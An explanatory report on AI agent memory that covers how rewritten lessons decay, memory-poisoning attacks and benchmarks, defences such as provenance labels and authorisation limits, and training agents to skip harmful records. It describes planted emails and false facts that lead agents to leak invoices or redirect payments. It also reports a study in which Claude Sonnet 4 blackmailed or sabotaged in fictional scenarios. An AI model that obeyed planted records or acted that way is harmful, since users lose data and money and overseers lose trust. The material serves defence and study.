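Wang and colleagues tested Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma-4-31B on three benchmarks. On average, the agents succeeded on 59.9% of new tasks with Anti-Persistence, 53.5% with logs alone, 49.0% with stored rules alone and 49.3% with both logs and rules. Adding stored rules to the logs made the agents worse on average. Anti-Persistence needed about 9.3 model calls per task, about the same as the 9.5 for logs alone.

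A narrower comparison changed only whether the agent kept the guidance after using it. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Model | Benchmark | Guidance discarded | Guidance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | ALFWorld | 54.7 | 26.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout | WebShop | 46.3 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | ALFWorld | 96.0 | 92.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | WebShop | 54.0 | 47.3 |

Discarding the guidance was better in all four cases. In a separate WebShop test, adding rules lowered Anti-Persistence's success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%, even though GPT-5.5 had approved them.

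The advantage over plain logs is less reliable because it depends on the controller's settings, such as how quickly old outcomes lose weight. On WebShop, Qwen3-Coder-Next scored 54.0% at the default value of that setting but 44.7% to 48.7% at the three other values tested, all below the 50.7% it reached with logs alone.

Discarding rules doesn't correct the logs, and it loses reliable rules along with false ones. In one small test, correct rules raised the success rate more than incorrect rules lowered it. On 30 tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 23% of the time without rules, 40% with correct rules and 20% with incorrect ones, a drop of about one task.

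### How rewriting spoils good lessons

A lesson can start out true and become false as a model revises it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested GPT-5.4 on 19 abstract puzzles that it had already solved without memory. The model updated its stored lessons after each puzzle, with access to the correct solution. After ten rounds, it solved only 52.6% of the same puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions in a single pass, it still solved every puzzle after 50 rounds.

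Starting from 100% exaggerates the loss, because the researchers picked puzzles the model had solved, and some of those successes may have been lucky. In their larger test, on 33 puzzles that the model had solved at least once in ten attempts, its average success per attempt was 58.5% without memory and 38.5% after ten rounds of updates.

To find out which part of updating lowers accuracy, the researchers restricted how GPT-5.4 could revise its memory. The table shows its accuracy in percent.

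| How the model updated its memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrote existing lessons | 43.2 |
| Only added lessons, with earlier ones in view | 50.0 |
| Added and deleted lessons but never edited them | 64.0 |
| Only added lessons, without seeing earlier ones | 70.0 |
| Kept the raw logs and wrote no lessons | 76.6 |

Zhang and colleagues call rewriting the most damaging step, but their figures suggest that the influence of old lessons on new ones does more harm. Allowing only additions gained 6.8 points, and hiding the earlier lessons gained another 20. Error reproduction could work in a similar way, since a wrong lesson that the model can see may shape the next one it writes.

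Newer models also have this problem when they manage their own memory. On a set of similar puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, peaked at 80% and ended at 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48%, still above where it started. Part of any fall from a peak is due to chance, but all four models tested ended at least 10 points below their peaks.

The lessons went wrong partly because the model merged experience from different kinds of problem and dropped the conditions under which a lesson held. Rewriting can also remove signs of doubt. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) reports that two memory products, Mem0 and LangMem, turned hedged remarks into settled facts. Agents then relied on how confidently a record was worded rather than on its source. Keeping the original log at least lets an agent look for the missing condition or hedge, as Lee and colleagues'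 system can by opening the log behind a lesson.

### How outside content becomes a memory

Agents read web pages, emails and files written by strangers, and can store what they find there. Memory poisoning means getting an agent to store a harmful record so that it influences later tasks. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely says the user wants invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that stores the claim as a preference could leak every later invoice, even after the email is no longer in its prompt.

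*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four ways an agent comes to store information. It may follow an explicit instruction to remember, apply a standing policy of saving whatever seems relevant, summarise a long session, or turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. In the last three, the model decides what to keep, so it can store false information just because it looks useful. If the system doesn't record the source, the agent later treats the information as its own knowledge.

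An adversary can manipulate the features a gate relies on. They can word a record like the tasks it is meant to affect, present it as a past success, state it confidently, or give it a recent date, which misled the small models in Hu and Ramachandran's tests. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) found that a system that judged records' trustworthiness from their content gave high trust to confident falsehoods. Looking for unusual records may not help either, because an adversary can plant many similar ones until they become the norm (*Proof-of-Execution Memory*, 2026).

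### What the poisoning benchmarks found

MPBench, a benchmark by Dash and colleagues, measures how often planted content gets into an agent's memory and, separately, how often the resulting record changes what the agent does in a later session. They ran 3,240 cases on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running GPT-OSS-120B. The planted content got into OpenClaw's memory in 34% of cases and HERMES's in 67%. Once stored, it influenced a later session 17% of the time for OpenClaw and 65% for HERMES. Multiplying the two rates for each kind of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES.

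Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to how freely each agent uses memory. HERMES saves information more readily and loads its memory into every session, while OpenClaw reads its memory only when it decides to search. The difference was largest for false information presented as ordinary fact, which got into OpenClaw's memory 8% of the time and HERMES's 65%. The explanation is plausible, but the study compared only two agents and didn't vary these features one at a time.

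MemoryDojo tests the same agent with different memory systems. In each of its 155 runs, the agent does a series of office, travel, banking or messaging tasks and encounters one planted item. The table gives results in percent for GPT-5.6 Luna on 93 of these runs. A run counts as affected if the agent did what the adversary wanted in at least one later session. For the last column, another model refined the planted text for each memory system.

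| Memory system | Item stored | Later sessions that retrieved it | Runs affected | Runs affected, refined text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9 | 89.8 | 45.7 | 71.0 |
| Memora | 97.9 | 86.2 | 38.7 | 66.7 |
| Graphiti | 98.4 | 33.4 | 24.7 | 30.1 |
| Letta | 98.9 | 64.9 | 16.7 | 50.5 |
| Mem0 | 60.8 | 56.7 | 14.5 | 39.8 |

The two systems that retrieved the item most often also had the most affected runs, which supports Dash and colleagues' explanation. But Letta retrieved it about twice as often as Graphiti and had fewer affected runs with the original text, so retrieval isn't the only factor.

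Planted records can multiply the same way honest errors do. An agent that acts on one may store an account of what it did, and that account preserves the harmful instruction. With refined text in A-MEM, about half of the later sessions that retrieved planted content received both the original and content derived from it, so deleting the original would have left the derived content in place.

A planted memory had less effect when the agent already had a long, harmless history. When Yang and colleagues began runs with about 48 ordinary conversations in memory, the planted item influenced at most 5.3% of later tasks, and none with Letta. It still influenced at least one task in 45% of the runs with Memora.

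### Why screening misses plausible falsehoods

The most obvious defence is to screen text before storing it. Dash and colleagues tried four existing detectors for hidden instructions. The best caught 84% of attacks with obvious signs, such as explicit commands, but only 42.5% of those without.

A detector may find nothing suspicious in a plain false statement. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) added false statements to a bank of user conversations. One said that a user had 15 Spotify playlists, when the user had 20. The false statements made up 1.2% of the bank and cut the system's accuracy on 120 questions from 85.0% to 30.0%. A screening system that worked well on hidden instructions stopped none of the 360 false statements. To recognise the playlist record as false, it would have needed to know how many playlists the user had.

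Records can also be harmless individually but misleading together. *MemPoison* (2026) notes that a check at storage can't take into account what the agent will later combine a record with. A second check at retrieval can help. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) screen records both when the agent stores them and when it retrieves them. The second screen treats memories as data, not commands, and removes any instruction that doesn't come from a trusted source. They report far fewer successful attacks with little loss of usefulness. But *MemForm* (2026) tested attacks on different stages of memory formation and found that protecting one stage doesn't necessarily protect the others.

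### Recording where each item came from

When the text of a record can't reveal whether it is false, its source may indicate how far to trust it. The system can label each record with the channel it arrived through, such as the user, an authenticated tool or a web page. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* sets a record's trust to the lower of two scores, one for its source and one for its content, so confident wording can't raise trust above the source's score. A related method is to sign records digitally. A signature proves which component wrote a record, but *Proof-of-Execution Memory* notes that a hijacked component can sign a false one.

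Using the label to rank search results is harder than it sounds. Karunanidhi's system scored each record partly by similarity, with weight *w*<sub>s</sub>, and partly by trust, with weight *w*<sub>t</sub>. The user's own conversations had a trust value of 0.7 and outside content had 0. Other things being equal, an outside record ranks above one of the user's only if its lead in similarity exceeds

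0.7 × *w*<sub>t</sub> / *w*<sub>s</sub>.

With the product's default weights of 0.15 for trust and 0.60 for similarity, a planted statement needed a similarity lead of 0.175 to outrank a more trusted record. The planted statements led by 0.32 because their wording resembled the questions, so the defence did almost nothing and accuracy was 31.7%. Changing the weights to 0.35 for trust and 0.45 for similarity raised the required lead to 0.544 and accuracy to 47.5%.

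The stronger setting worked by excluding nearly all outside content. When Karunanidhi labelled the records that held the true answers as outside content, with no planted statements in the bank, accuracy fell from 85.8% to 4.2%. He concludes that no choice of weights would work, but he tested only two, and a required lead just above 0.32 might do less damage. He suggests instead limiting how many of the retrieved records can come from outside, which would still let some in, but he hasn't tested this.

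### Limiting what a record can authorise

A system can let an agent read outside content but restrict which actions that content can justify. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) proposes a design in which a record from an untrusted source can inform an answer but can't determine a consequential detail, such as the recipient of a payment. The agent may act on that detail only if two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user approves that exact action. Anything the agent derives from untrusted content is also labeled untrusted, including its own notes paraphrasing an untrusted web page.

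In tests on eight leading models, no attack succeeded against this design. Against other defences, attacks that disguised where content came from succeeded up to 68% of the time. Louck also used software to check all 3,270 states of a simplified version and found no way to bypass the rule. These guarantees assume that the source labels are correct. They also don't cover the agent's answers, so a false record could still lead it to tell a user the wrong number of playlists.

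Louck reports no loss on legitimate tasks, but those tests included cases where trusted sources could confirm the outside information. When there is no second source, the agent has to ask the user. An agent that works mostly from emails and web pages might have to ask often.

Requiring sources to agree helps only when they are independent. Suppose two sources each give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, they will be wrong in about 1.2% of the cases where they agree (0.01 / 0.82), which is slightly too often to meet a 99% accuracy bar. If the second source copies the first, they will be wrong 10% of the time. Several notes in a memory bank may all come from one email or one mistaken run, so it would be a mistake to count them as independent.

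### Working out the answer again without memory

An agent can also first answer without memory, as TAG does, and look for further evidence if its answer differs from the record's recommendation. This works for the false note about the database connection, because the agent can check the migration version itself. It doesn't work for facts stored only in memory, such as a user's allergy. And if the model shares the record's mistake, the two answers will agree and the agent won't look further.

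Anti-Persistence derives lessons from the logs again, which is a weaker check. This can correct a bad summary of an accurate log, but a planted log would produce a false lesson each time.

### What defences cost when nobody is attacking

Most of what an agent handles is harmless, so a defence must also be judged on ordinary use. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, ran four defences on conversations without attacks, using Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The defences increased token use by 0% to 4.5%, and none measurably reduced accuracy, although the test could have missed a loss of a few points.

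One defence, which asked a model to judge each record when the agent retrieved it, raised many false alarms that the accuracy figures did not reveal. It withheld at least one record from 14.9% of questions. A reviewer examined 50 of the withheld records and found that the content justified only two of the decisions. The study can't show the drawbacks of source checks, because its data treated every message as coming from the user, so the check had nothing to block.

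### Whether to drop all memory under attack

An agent that suspects an attack could stop using its memory altogether. The argument for this is that screening misses plausible falsehoods, other records can be derived from planted ones, and a record can't mislead an agent that never reads it. *MemLineage* (2026) accepts that turning off recall can be effective, but objects that doing so treats useful records the same as dangerous ones.

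Karunanidhi's results show how much an agent could lose by dropping its memory. The agent answered 30.0% of questions correctly with the poisoned memory and 4.2% when it couldn't retrieve the records that held the answers, but in the second case it nearly always said that it didn't know. Suppose a right answer scores 1, declining scores 0, and every other answer from the poisoned memory was false. Dropping memory is then better if the penalty for a false answer is more than about 0.37, which it easily could be. The argument for dropping memory has some force for questions where a mistake is serious.

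The case for switching off the whole memory after an alarm is much weaker for actions, because an adversary who can't delete a record could get the agent to ignore it by making an attack obvious enough to detect. The agent would then lose its warnings, including the note about the command that wiped a customer's files. False alarms would have the same effect without an adversary. If every alarm in Bhowmik's test had switched off the whole memory, the agent would have lost it on about one question in seven.

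An agent that suspects its records are false should treat permissions and warnings differently. In the earlier deletion example, the agent needed more than 99% confidence to follow a permission but only 1% to heed a warning. If a suspected attack lowers its confidence in every record from 99.5% to 50%, it should stop relying on the permission but continue to heed the warning.

Adversaries can plant warnings too. One false warning causes an unnecessary check, but hundreds could stop the agent from getting anything done. Some warnings also include an instruction, such as a message that a supplier's bank account is no longer safe and that payments should go to a new one. The agent should respond by contacting the supplier through a trusted channel, and should not pay the new account on the basis of the message.

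An agent that suspects an attack can therefore stop relying on records that would authorise an irreversible step, still treat warnings as reasons to check, and leave the memory bank intact for a person to inspect. If it can't tell the two kinds of record apart, it should pause irreversible actions and ask the user, because ignoring all its memory would mean ignoring the warnings too.

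## Training an agent to set memory aside

A developer can write some of these rules into software, such as pausing irreversible actions after an alarm, but no list of rules covers every record that doesn't apply. The alternative is to train a model to decide which records to use, if any.

### Why success and failure teach so little

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training makes the choices in its better attempts more likely. Suppose an agent reads a record about a locked database and then fixes the bug. Its success doesn't show whether the record helped, because the agent might have fixed the bug anyway. *Ask Only When Needed* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that failure is also ambiguous, because it doesn't show whether the agent searched its memory needlessly, at the wrong moment or with too vague a query.

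Suppose the agent fixes 80% of such bugs without the record and 70% with it. If it reads the record every time, its success rate in training is 70%, and there are no attempts without the record to compare that with. A model that has already learned to use memory rarely works without it. If it ignores memory 1% of the time, every attempt will use memory in 92% of groups of eight.

### Group-relative policy optimisation

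Several teams have tackled this problem with versions of group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a training method from the 2024 paper *DeepSeekMath*. The model attempts the same task several times, and GRPO scores each attempt against the others. If attempt *j* earns reward *r*<sub>j</sub>, its advantage is

*A*<sub>j</sub> = (*r*<sub>j</sub> − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group).

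If two of four attempts succeed and earn 1 each, and the other two fail and earn 0, the average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure has an advantage of −1. Training raises the probability of every token in the successful attempts and lowers it for every token in the failed ones, with limits on how far the model can change.

Every decision in an attempt gets the same advantage, whether the decision was good or bad. *GlanceNav* (2026), which trains agents to follow directions through buildings, points out that this signal is coarse for a long task and vanishes when every attempt in a group fails. If every attempt used memory, comparing them can only show which ways of using it worked better.

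The decision whether to use memory can also be a very small part of the output. If the decision takes one token and 138 tokens of guidance follow, an update that averages over tokens gives the decision less than 1% of the weight.

### How Mem-π learns to abstain

*Mem-π* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) solves both problems by forcing the comparison and scoring the decision separately. In place of a searchable memory bank, it uses a separate memory model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, that learns from past runs and writes a hint for the agent to read before each new task. A developer can't delete a single past experience from such a model but can still leave out the hint, so the decision is much like choosing whether to inject a record.

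The memory model first learns to imitate hints that other software distilled from earlier runs. At this point it always writes one. It then learns when a hint is worth writing:

1. The researchers add two tokens to the model's vocabulary, one for abstaining and one for generating a hint. Every output begins with one of them, and both start with a probability of about 50%.
2. For each training task, the software forces one run to abstain and has the model write a hint in each of the others.
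3. The agent attempts the task in every run, earning 1 for success and 0 for failure. A hint costs up to 0.1, in proportion to its length.
4. The software takes the reward of the abstaining run and subtracts the average reward of the runs with hints. The result is the advantage of abstaining, and it trains only the choice between the two tokens.
5. If the hints did better on average than abstaining, the software also compares them with one another and trains their wording. Otherwise, it leaves the wording alone.

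Wang and colleagues used groups of four runs, but a group of eight makes the arithmetic clearer. Suppose the abstaining run succeeds and three of the seven runs with hints succeed. Before the length penalty, the advantage of abstaining is

1 − 3/7 ≈ 0.57.

The choice to abstain gets an advantage of +0.57, and the choice to write a hint gets −0.57 in all seven other runs, including the three that succeeded. Ordinary GRPO would have rewarded the choice to write a hint in those three runs. If each hint is 128 tokens long, half the maximum, it lowers the reward for its run by 0.05, and the advantage of abstaining rises to 0.62.

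If the abstaining run had failed instead, its advantage would have been −0.43 before the length penalty, and training would have favoured writing a hint. The wording of the three hints that led to success would have scored about +1.15, and the wording of the other four −0.87.

Apart from the length penalty, the expected advantage of abstaining is the negative of the memory value, so Mem-π trains on a quantity that a similarity score can't provide. But a single group gives a very noisy estimate because it has only one run without memory. If the agent succeeds 60% of the time without hints and 50% of the time with them, the abstaining run fails in 40% of groups, and the update then usually discourages abstaining even though it is the better choice. Training relies on these errors averaging out over many tasks.

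The researchers tested Mem-π on web browsing, business software, terminal commands and household tasks. With GPT-5.4-mini as the agent, the average success rate rose from 45.3% without memory to 55.4% with Mem-π. The best competing system, which learns which stored records to retrieve, reached 50.0%. The table shows how different versions performed on two of the benchmarks, in percent.

| Version | WebArena (browsing) | ALFWorld (household) |
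|---|---|---|
| No memory | 27.1 | 85.3 |
| Most similar stored hint | 31.4 | 87.1 |
| Mem-π after imitation only | 35.0 | 90.0 |
| Mem-π with ordinary GRPO | 38.3 | 87.1 |
| Full Mem-π | 43.1 | 91.6 |

The forced comparison raised scores by more than four points on both benchmarks. On ALFWorld, the system performed worse after ordinary GRPO than after imitation alone. Starting the two tokens at equal probability also led the model to abstain more often, on 34% of WebArena tasks compared with about 21% when the abstaining token started near zero.

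The same training also improved the hints, so abstaining accounts for only part of the improvement. On one of WebArena's five sites, a content-management system, success rose from 17.4% after imitation to 42.8% with the full method. That site accounts for about five of the eight percentage points that reinforcement learning added on WebArena. The clearest evidence that Mem-π avoids harm is a set of ten tasks that the agent solved both on its own and with Mem-π, but not with the most similar stored hint. In one task, a user wanted the best storage for 40 game cards, and the stored hint narrowed the search to one kind of case. Mem-π abstained, and the agent searched more broadly.

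### Comparing runs with memory on and off

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Memory Do GUI Agents Really Need?*, turned memory on for half the runs in each group and off for the other half. Their agents operate phone apps, and their memory is a running list of what the agent has found and finished during the current task, not a store of past experience. A run with memory on loses reward in proportion to the share of steps that use it, so memory has to improve the result enough to make up for that loss.

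Splitting runs evenly between those with and without memory measures the effect of memory more precisely. With *n* runs, *k* of them without memory, the standard error of the difference is proportional to √(1/*k* + 1/(*n* − *k*)), assuming that results vary equally in both conditions. For eight runs, it is about a third smaller with an even split than with Mem-π's one run without memory and seven with it. But an even split leaves fewer hints to compare when training their wording.

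On the AndroidWorld benchmark, an agent based on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL used memory on 45.7% of tasks and succeeded on 74.8% after ordinary GRPO. After paired training, it used memory on 31.9% and succeeded on 76.6%. A second benchmark, MobileWorld, showed a similar pattern. However, the paired version also added the penalty for using memory, and that penalty alone could explain the drop in use.

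Cai and colleagues make the comparison partway through a task. Whenever their agent searches its memory, the software replays the task up to that point and lets the agent continue without searching. The software gives the search a bonus if it led to a better or faster result, and an equal penalty if the result was worse or slower. With Qwen2.5-7B on simulated science experiments, removing this reward lowered the success rate from 70.5% to 65.0% and raised the average number of steps from 17 to 27.

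This bonus applies only to searches the agent chose to make, so it doesn't directly teach the agent about useful searches it missed. The bonus also requires software that can restore an earlier state exactly. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be possible when actions can't be undone, which is when a wrong record can do the most damage. A developer would have to train the agent on a simulated copy of the customer database, and what the agent learned would have to carry over to the real one.

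### Choosing one record or none

*CounterMem* (Pu, Tang and Zhang, 2026) keeps the language model fixed and trains a small separate network to choose a record. It also changes how records are created. When an action fails, the software tries up to four small edits to that action from a copy of the same state. It stores the edits that a test shows to be better, along with a condition for using them.

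For example, a database query for people aged at least 18 might wrongly use `age > 18`. The software confirms that `age >= 18` gives the right result, and stores the correction with the condition that it applies only when a request includes the boundary value. The locked-database record lacked this kind of condition.

On a new task, the model drafts an action without memory. A filter removes records whose conditions don't fit, and a search returns up to three of the rest. The network then picks one record or none, and the model revises its draft if it receives a record.

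The network learns by predicting the total reward that each choice will bring. Solving the task adds 1 to the reward. Each call to the testing software subtracts 0.15, each failed attempt another 0.25, and every 10,000 tokens 0.02. Early in training, 30% of choices are random so that training covers unfamiliar ones, and this later falls to 5%. With three records available, random choice alone results in skipping memory 7.5% of the time at first. Training doesn't include matched runs with and without a record, so the network has to estimate the effect of memory from different tasks.

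With gpt-oss-120b, CounterMem raised scores by an average of 12.6 points across twelve benchmarks and two types of agent. In 600 paired runs, memory turned failure into success 94 more times than it turned success into failure, compared with 13 more times for an existing system called ReasoningBank. Memory still did considerable harm in some areas. On program verification, it made 17 of 120 tasks succeed that would otherwise have failed, but caused 11 to fail that would otherwise have succeeded.

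CounterMem also did better on look-alike tasks, where a familiar correction is wrong. One such task asks for people strictly older than 18. Of the records CounterMem used on these tasks, 11.8% did harm, compared with 27.6% for ReasoningBank. When the researchers removed CounterMem's stored conditions, its figure rose to 34.2%. The test favours stored conditions, because the researchers kept a look-alike task only after a check confirmed that the stored condition was false there.

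These results don't show that training the network helped. Pu and colleagues didn't compare the trained network with a fixed rule for choosing records, and the stored conditions have much of their effect before the network chooses. CounterMem is better evidence for writing down when a correction applies than for learning when to skip memory.

### Unneeded memory and dangerous memory

Mem-π abstained much more often on easy tasks than on hard ones. Wang and colleagues sorted WebArena tasks by how often the agent succeeded without memory, and Mem-π abstained on about 71% of the easiest tasks and 13% of the hardest. The details of this breakdown need some caution because the largest gain in success for any difficulty group is 9.7 points, while the average gain on WebArena was 16.0 points with GPT-5.4-mini and 18.2 with the agent used in training. An average can't exceed the largest of its parts,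 so the figures must come from different measurements.

The reward explains why Mem-π would abstain on easy tasks. If all the runs in a group succeed, their rewards differ only in the length penalty, which favours abstaining over giving a typical hint by about 0.05. The model can therefore learn that a hint is unneeded even if no hint has done harm.

Whether a record is dangerous depends on whether it applies and what the agent might damage by following it, and the difficulty of the task determines neither. In the permission check, the agent reported the bug correctly without its note, so a model that had learned to withhold memory on easy tasks might well have left the note out. But an agent that solves only half of cases like the stale migration needs help, and the locked-database record appears to provide it. A model that had learned to supply memory when the agent often fails would supply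 the wrong fix.

A success-or-failure reward can teach an agent to take disastrous risks. Suppose a habit of trusting old permissions raises the success rate by 1 percentage point on 999 tasks and wipes a customer's files on the thousandth. If wiping the files counts as one lost success, the habit gains about 10 successes and loses 1, so training reinforces it. If the damage is actually as bad as losing 99 successes, the habit does far more harm than good, but the reward still counts the damage as one failure.

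Such a case may also never come up in training. Mem-π's reinforcement learning ran for 200 steps of eight tasks each, or 1,600 tasks counting repeats. If one task in a thousand had a record that could lead to disaster, there would be a 20% chance that training included no such task.

### Near misses and unequal penalties

One remedy is to train the agent on many more near misses than it would meet in practice. For the database errors, a developer could build pairs of tasks with almost identical logs, one with a locked database and one with a stale migration, and supply the same record for both. An agent that always followed the record would fail on half of the tasks, and one that always ignored it would lose useful help on the other half. To do well on both, the agent has to find the fact that distinguishes them. MemHarness tests its agent with one-fact edits, which could supply many such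 pairs.

Oversampling changes how often records apply, so a developer has to correct any probabilities the model learns. In terms of odds, the correction is

odds in use = odds in training × (share that apply ÷ share that don't, in use) / (the same ratio in training).

Suppose half of the records apply in training but 99% apply in use. A record that the trained model rates as 50% likely to apply then has a 99% chance of applying. Without the correction, the agent would discard many good records.

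Training methods can also concentrate computation where it is most informative. UpliftMem, built by Liang and colleagues, assigns extra runs to the sets of records where another measurement is most likely to improve the retriever's decisions. In *Remember When It Matters*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a memory model that monitors an agent and either sends it a reminder from earlier in the task or sends nothing. It is hard to judge dozens of such choices from a single result at the end, so they concentrated training on the turns most likely to have affected that result.

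Before training, Qwen3.5-27B lowered the agent's average reward from 0.709 to 0.693. Training it to imitate a stronger model raised the reward to 0.720, and training with GRPO raised it to 0.734. On a separate set of 85 terminal tasks, the trained model raised success from 37.6% to 41.1%, a difference of three tasks.

A developer can also penalise the worst mistakes more heavily. *Critical-State RL* (2026) does this for an agent that has to delete something from its full memory to make room. The reward is −1.0 for wiping the whole memory and −0.5 for trying to add a record without making room. On average, counting a case ten times as heavily has much the same effect as including it ten times as often, but the model learns more from ten different cases than from ten copies of one.

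Ordinary GRPO can cancel the effect of a larger penalty because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which grows with the penalty. Suppose seven of eight runs succeed and one leaves a bug unfixed. With rewards of 1 and 0, the failed run has an advantage of −2.65 and the others +0.38. If the failed run instead wipes a database and gets a reward of −99, the advantages are the same.

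Mem-π's score for the decision avoids this because it is a plain difference in reward. If the abstaining run and six of the seven runs with hints succeed, the advantage of abstaining is 0.14 when the remaining run earns 0, and 14.3 when it earns −99. An advantage that large could make training unstable, so a developer might have to cap the penalty and include more of the dangerous cases instead.

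Giving the agent a way to abstain may matter more than a heavier penalty. *Learning When to Remember* reports an offline replay of RSCB-MC, the controller that penalises wrong records. Removing the option to abstain raised wrong injections from 0% to 17.5%, while removing the part of the objective that accounts for risk left them at 0%. The replay was small and included no live agent, so it only hints at how trained agents would behave.

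### Explaining why a record doesn't apply

An agent trained on near misses can learn to handle others of the same kind, but a developer also wants it to handle situations that nobody thought to include in its training. The best evidence on how to teach this comes from research on a different behaviour.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Claude Sonnet 4 would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime in fictional scenarios that gave it a motive. It did so 22% of the time on average. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant faced similar temptations and behaved well lowered the rate only to 15%.

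The researchers then generated new transcripts with extra instructions, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to be open about uncertainty. They removed the instructions before training, but the assistant's responses now tended to discuss why the right action was right. Training on these transcripts lowered the rate to about 3%, and training on a larger set lowered it to about 1%.

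Training on about 3 million tokens of conversations worked as well as training on the large set of scenarios, which contained 85 million. In these conversations, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice, so the model never had to resist temptation itself. The model trained on them also behaved better on a broader assessment, while training on scenarios like those in the test improved the test scores much more than behaviour elsewhere.

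A developer could try the same approach with memory. A demonstration without reasons would show an agent skipping the locked-database record and upgrading the tables. A demonstration with reasons would have the agent explain that the record applies only if another process holds a lock, check for one, find none, and then compare the migration versions. In place of the advice conversations, the developer might use ones in which a user asks whether last year's instructions for a server failure still suit this year's system.

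There are two reasons to expect a smaller benefit. A model can usually tell that blackmail is wrong from the scenario in front of it, but it can't tell that a migration is stale without checking. Explanations might teach an agent to look for the deciding fact, but the agent still has to find it. Kutasov and colleagues also don't fully separate the effect of reasons from that of better responses overall. When they skipped the final step of rewriting the advice to fit Claude's guiding principles, the rate of bad behaviour rose from about 1% to 19%.

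### The risk of teaching blanket distrust

An agent trained on many bad records may learn to ignore every record. Suppose half the records in training apply, and the agent receives a reward of 1 for using one that applies and −4 for using one that doesn't. Its average reward is −1.5 if it uses every record, 0 if it ignores every record, and 0.5 if it uses only those that apply. Ignoring every record gives three-quarters of the possible improvement over using every record, and is far easier to learn than telling which ones apply.

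MemHarness may have learned something close to this in its simulated shop, where Wu and colleagues found that it rejected most records whether or not they applied. If a developer tested it only on records that didn't apply, the agent would look careful because it would be right to reject them.

Ordinary GRPO can't correct an agent that always abstains from using memory, or one that never abstains, because it has no runs of the other kind for comparison. Mem-π avoids this by forcing runs with and without memory in every group. The training tasks must also include some that the agent can't do without a record, such as a recipe request from a user with an allergy, and some where the record is a warning. If nearly all the harmful records in training are permissions and old fixes, and nearly all the warnings are sound, the agent may learn to treat warnings differently.

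Rewarding an agent for choosing records by their effect on the current task doesn't necessarily make it use fewer of them. *MemComposer* (2026) trains a model this way to assemble a set of records. After training, the model chose more records than before, including more that ranked low on similarity. It also favoured records of past successes less, since records of failures can be instructive. In one case, the agent succeeded in all four attempts with five records in the order the model chose, but in none when the same records were sorted by similarity. Training the agent on only the sorted version would have taught it to ignore five useful records.

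## Measuring whether an agent ignores the right memories

Average success is a poor measure of whether an agent ignores the right records. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks and would succeed on 60% of them without memory. Memory raises its success rate to 75% on 900 of the tasks and lowers it to 20% on the other 100. Total successes rise from 600 to 695, even though the success rate on the 100 tasks falls by 40 percentage points. A perfect gate would allow memory only on the 900 tasks, for a total of 675 + 60 = 735 successes.

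Another memory system might have the same average by raising success to 69.5% on every task. A gate could not improve it because memory would not lower success on any task.

### Counting help, harm and missed chances

A developer learns more by having the agent attempt each task with and without memory, then counting the tasks that memory helped separately from those it hurt, as in the tests of TAG and CounterMem.

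Running each task once with memory and once without gives noisy counts, because an agent's results vary by chance. If the two runs in the example are independent, memory will appear to help about 278 tasks and hurt about 183. The net gain of 95 tasks is correct, but 135 of the 183 tasks that memory appears to hurt are among the 900 where it makes success more likely.

In MemDev-Bench, Chen and colleagues ran each task three times with memory and three times without, then compared every run with memory to every run without it. On 50 tasks that the agent could usually solve alone, a history of related tasks turned failure into success in 3.4% of comparisons and success into failure in 2.5%, on average across five memory systems. Adding unrelated tasks to the history barely changed the gains (3.2%) but raised the losses to 3.7%. With only 50 tasks, the rise in losses could be chance, though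 losses also rose on 133 harder tasks, from 7.1% to 8.0%.

To judge a gate, a developer also needs to know which records it let through:

- The false-positive injection rate is the share of inapplicable records that the gate lets through.
- The missed reuse rate is the share of helpful records that the gate sets aside.
- Coverage is the share of all retrieved records that the gate lets through, and risk is the share of those that don't apply.

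The table shows these measures for the example, assuming that each task comes with one record. The records for the 900 tasks are good, meaning that they apply to the task, and the records for the other 100 are bad. The moderate gate blocks 80 of the bad records and 100 of the good ones. The cautious gate blocks all 100 bad records and 600 good ones.

| Gate | False-positive injection | Missed reuse | Coverage | Risk | Tasks solved |
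|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allows everything | 100% | 0% | 100% | 10% | 695 |
| Moderate | 20% | 11% | 82% | 2.4% | 712 |
| Cautious | 0% | 67% | 30% | 0% | 645 |
| Blocks everything | 0% | 100% | 0% | – | 600 |
| Perfect | 0% | 0% | 90% | 0% | 735 |

The cautious gate never injects a bad record, yet the agent solves fewer tasks with it than with no gate. Developers can adjust the threshold of most gates and plot how risk changes with coverage. A gate that picks records at random has a risk of about 10% at any coverage, while one that ranks them perfectly has no risk until coverage passes 90%.

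These measures count all mistakes equally. Suppose an ordinary failure is a loss of 1, but on 10 of the 100 tasks where memory hurts, following the wrong record destroys data, for a loss of 99. Without memory, the agent fails 400 times, for a total loss of 400. With memory, it fails only 305 times, but if all eight failures on those 10 tasks come from following the record, the total loss rises to 297 + 8 × 99 = 1,089.

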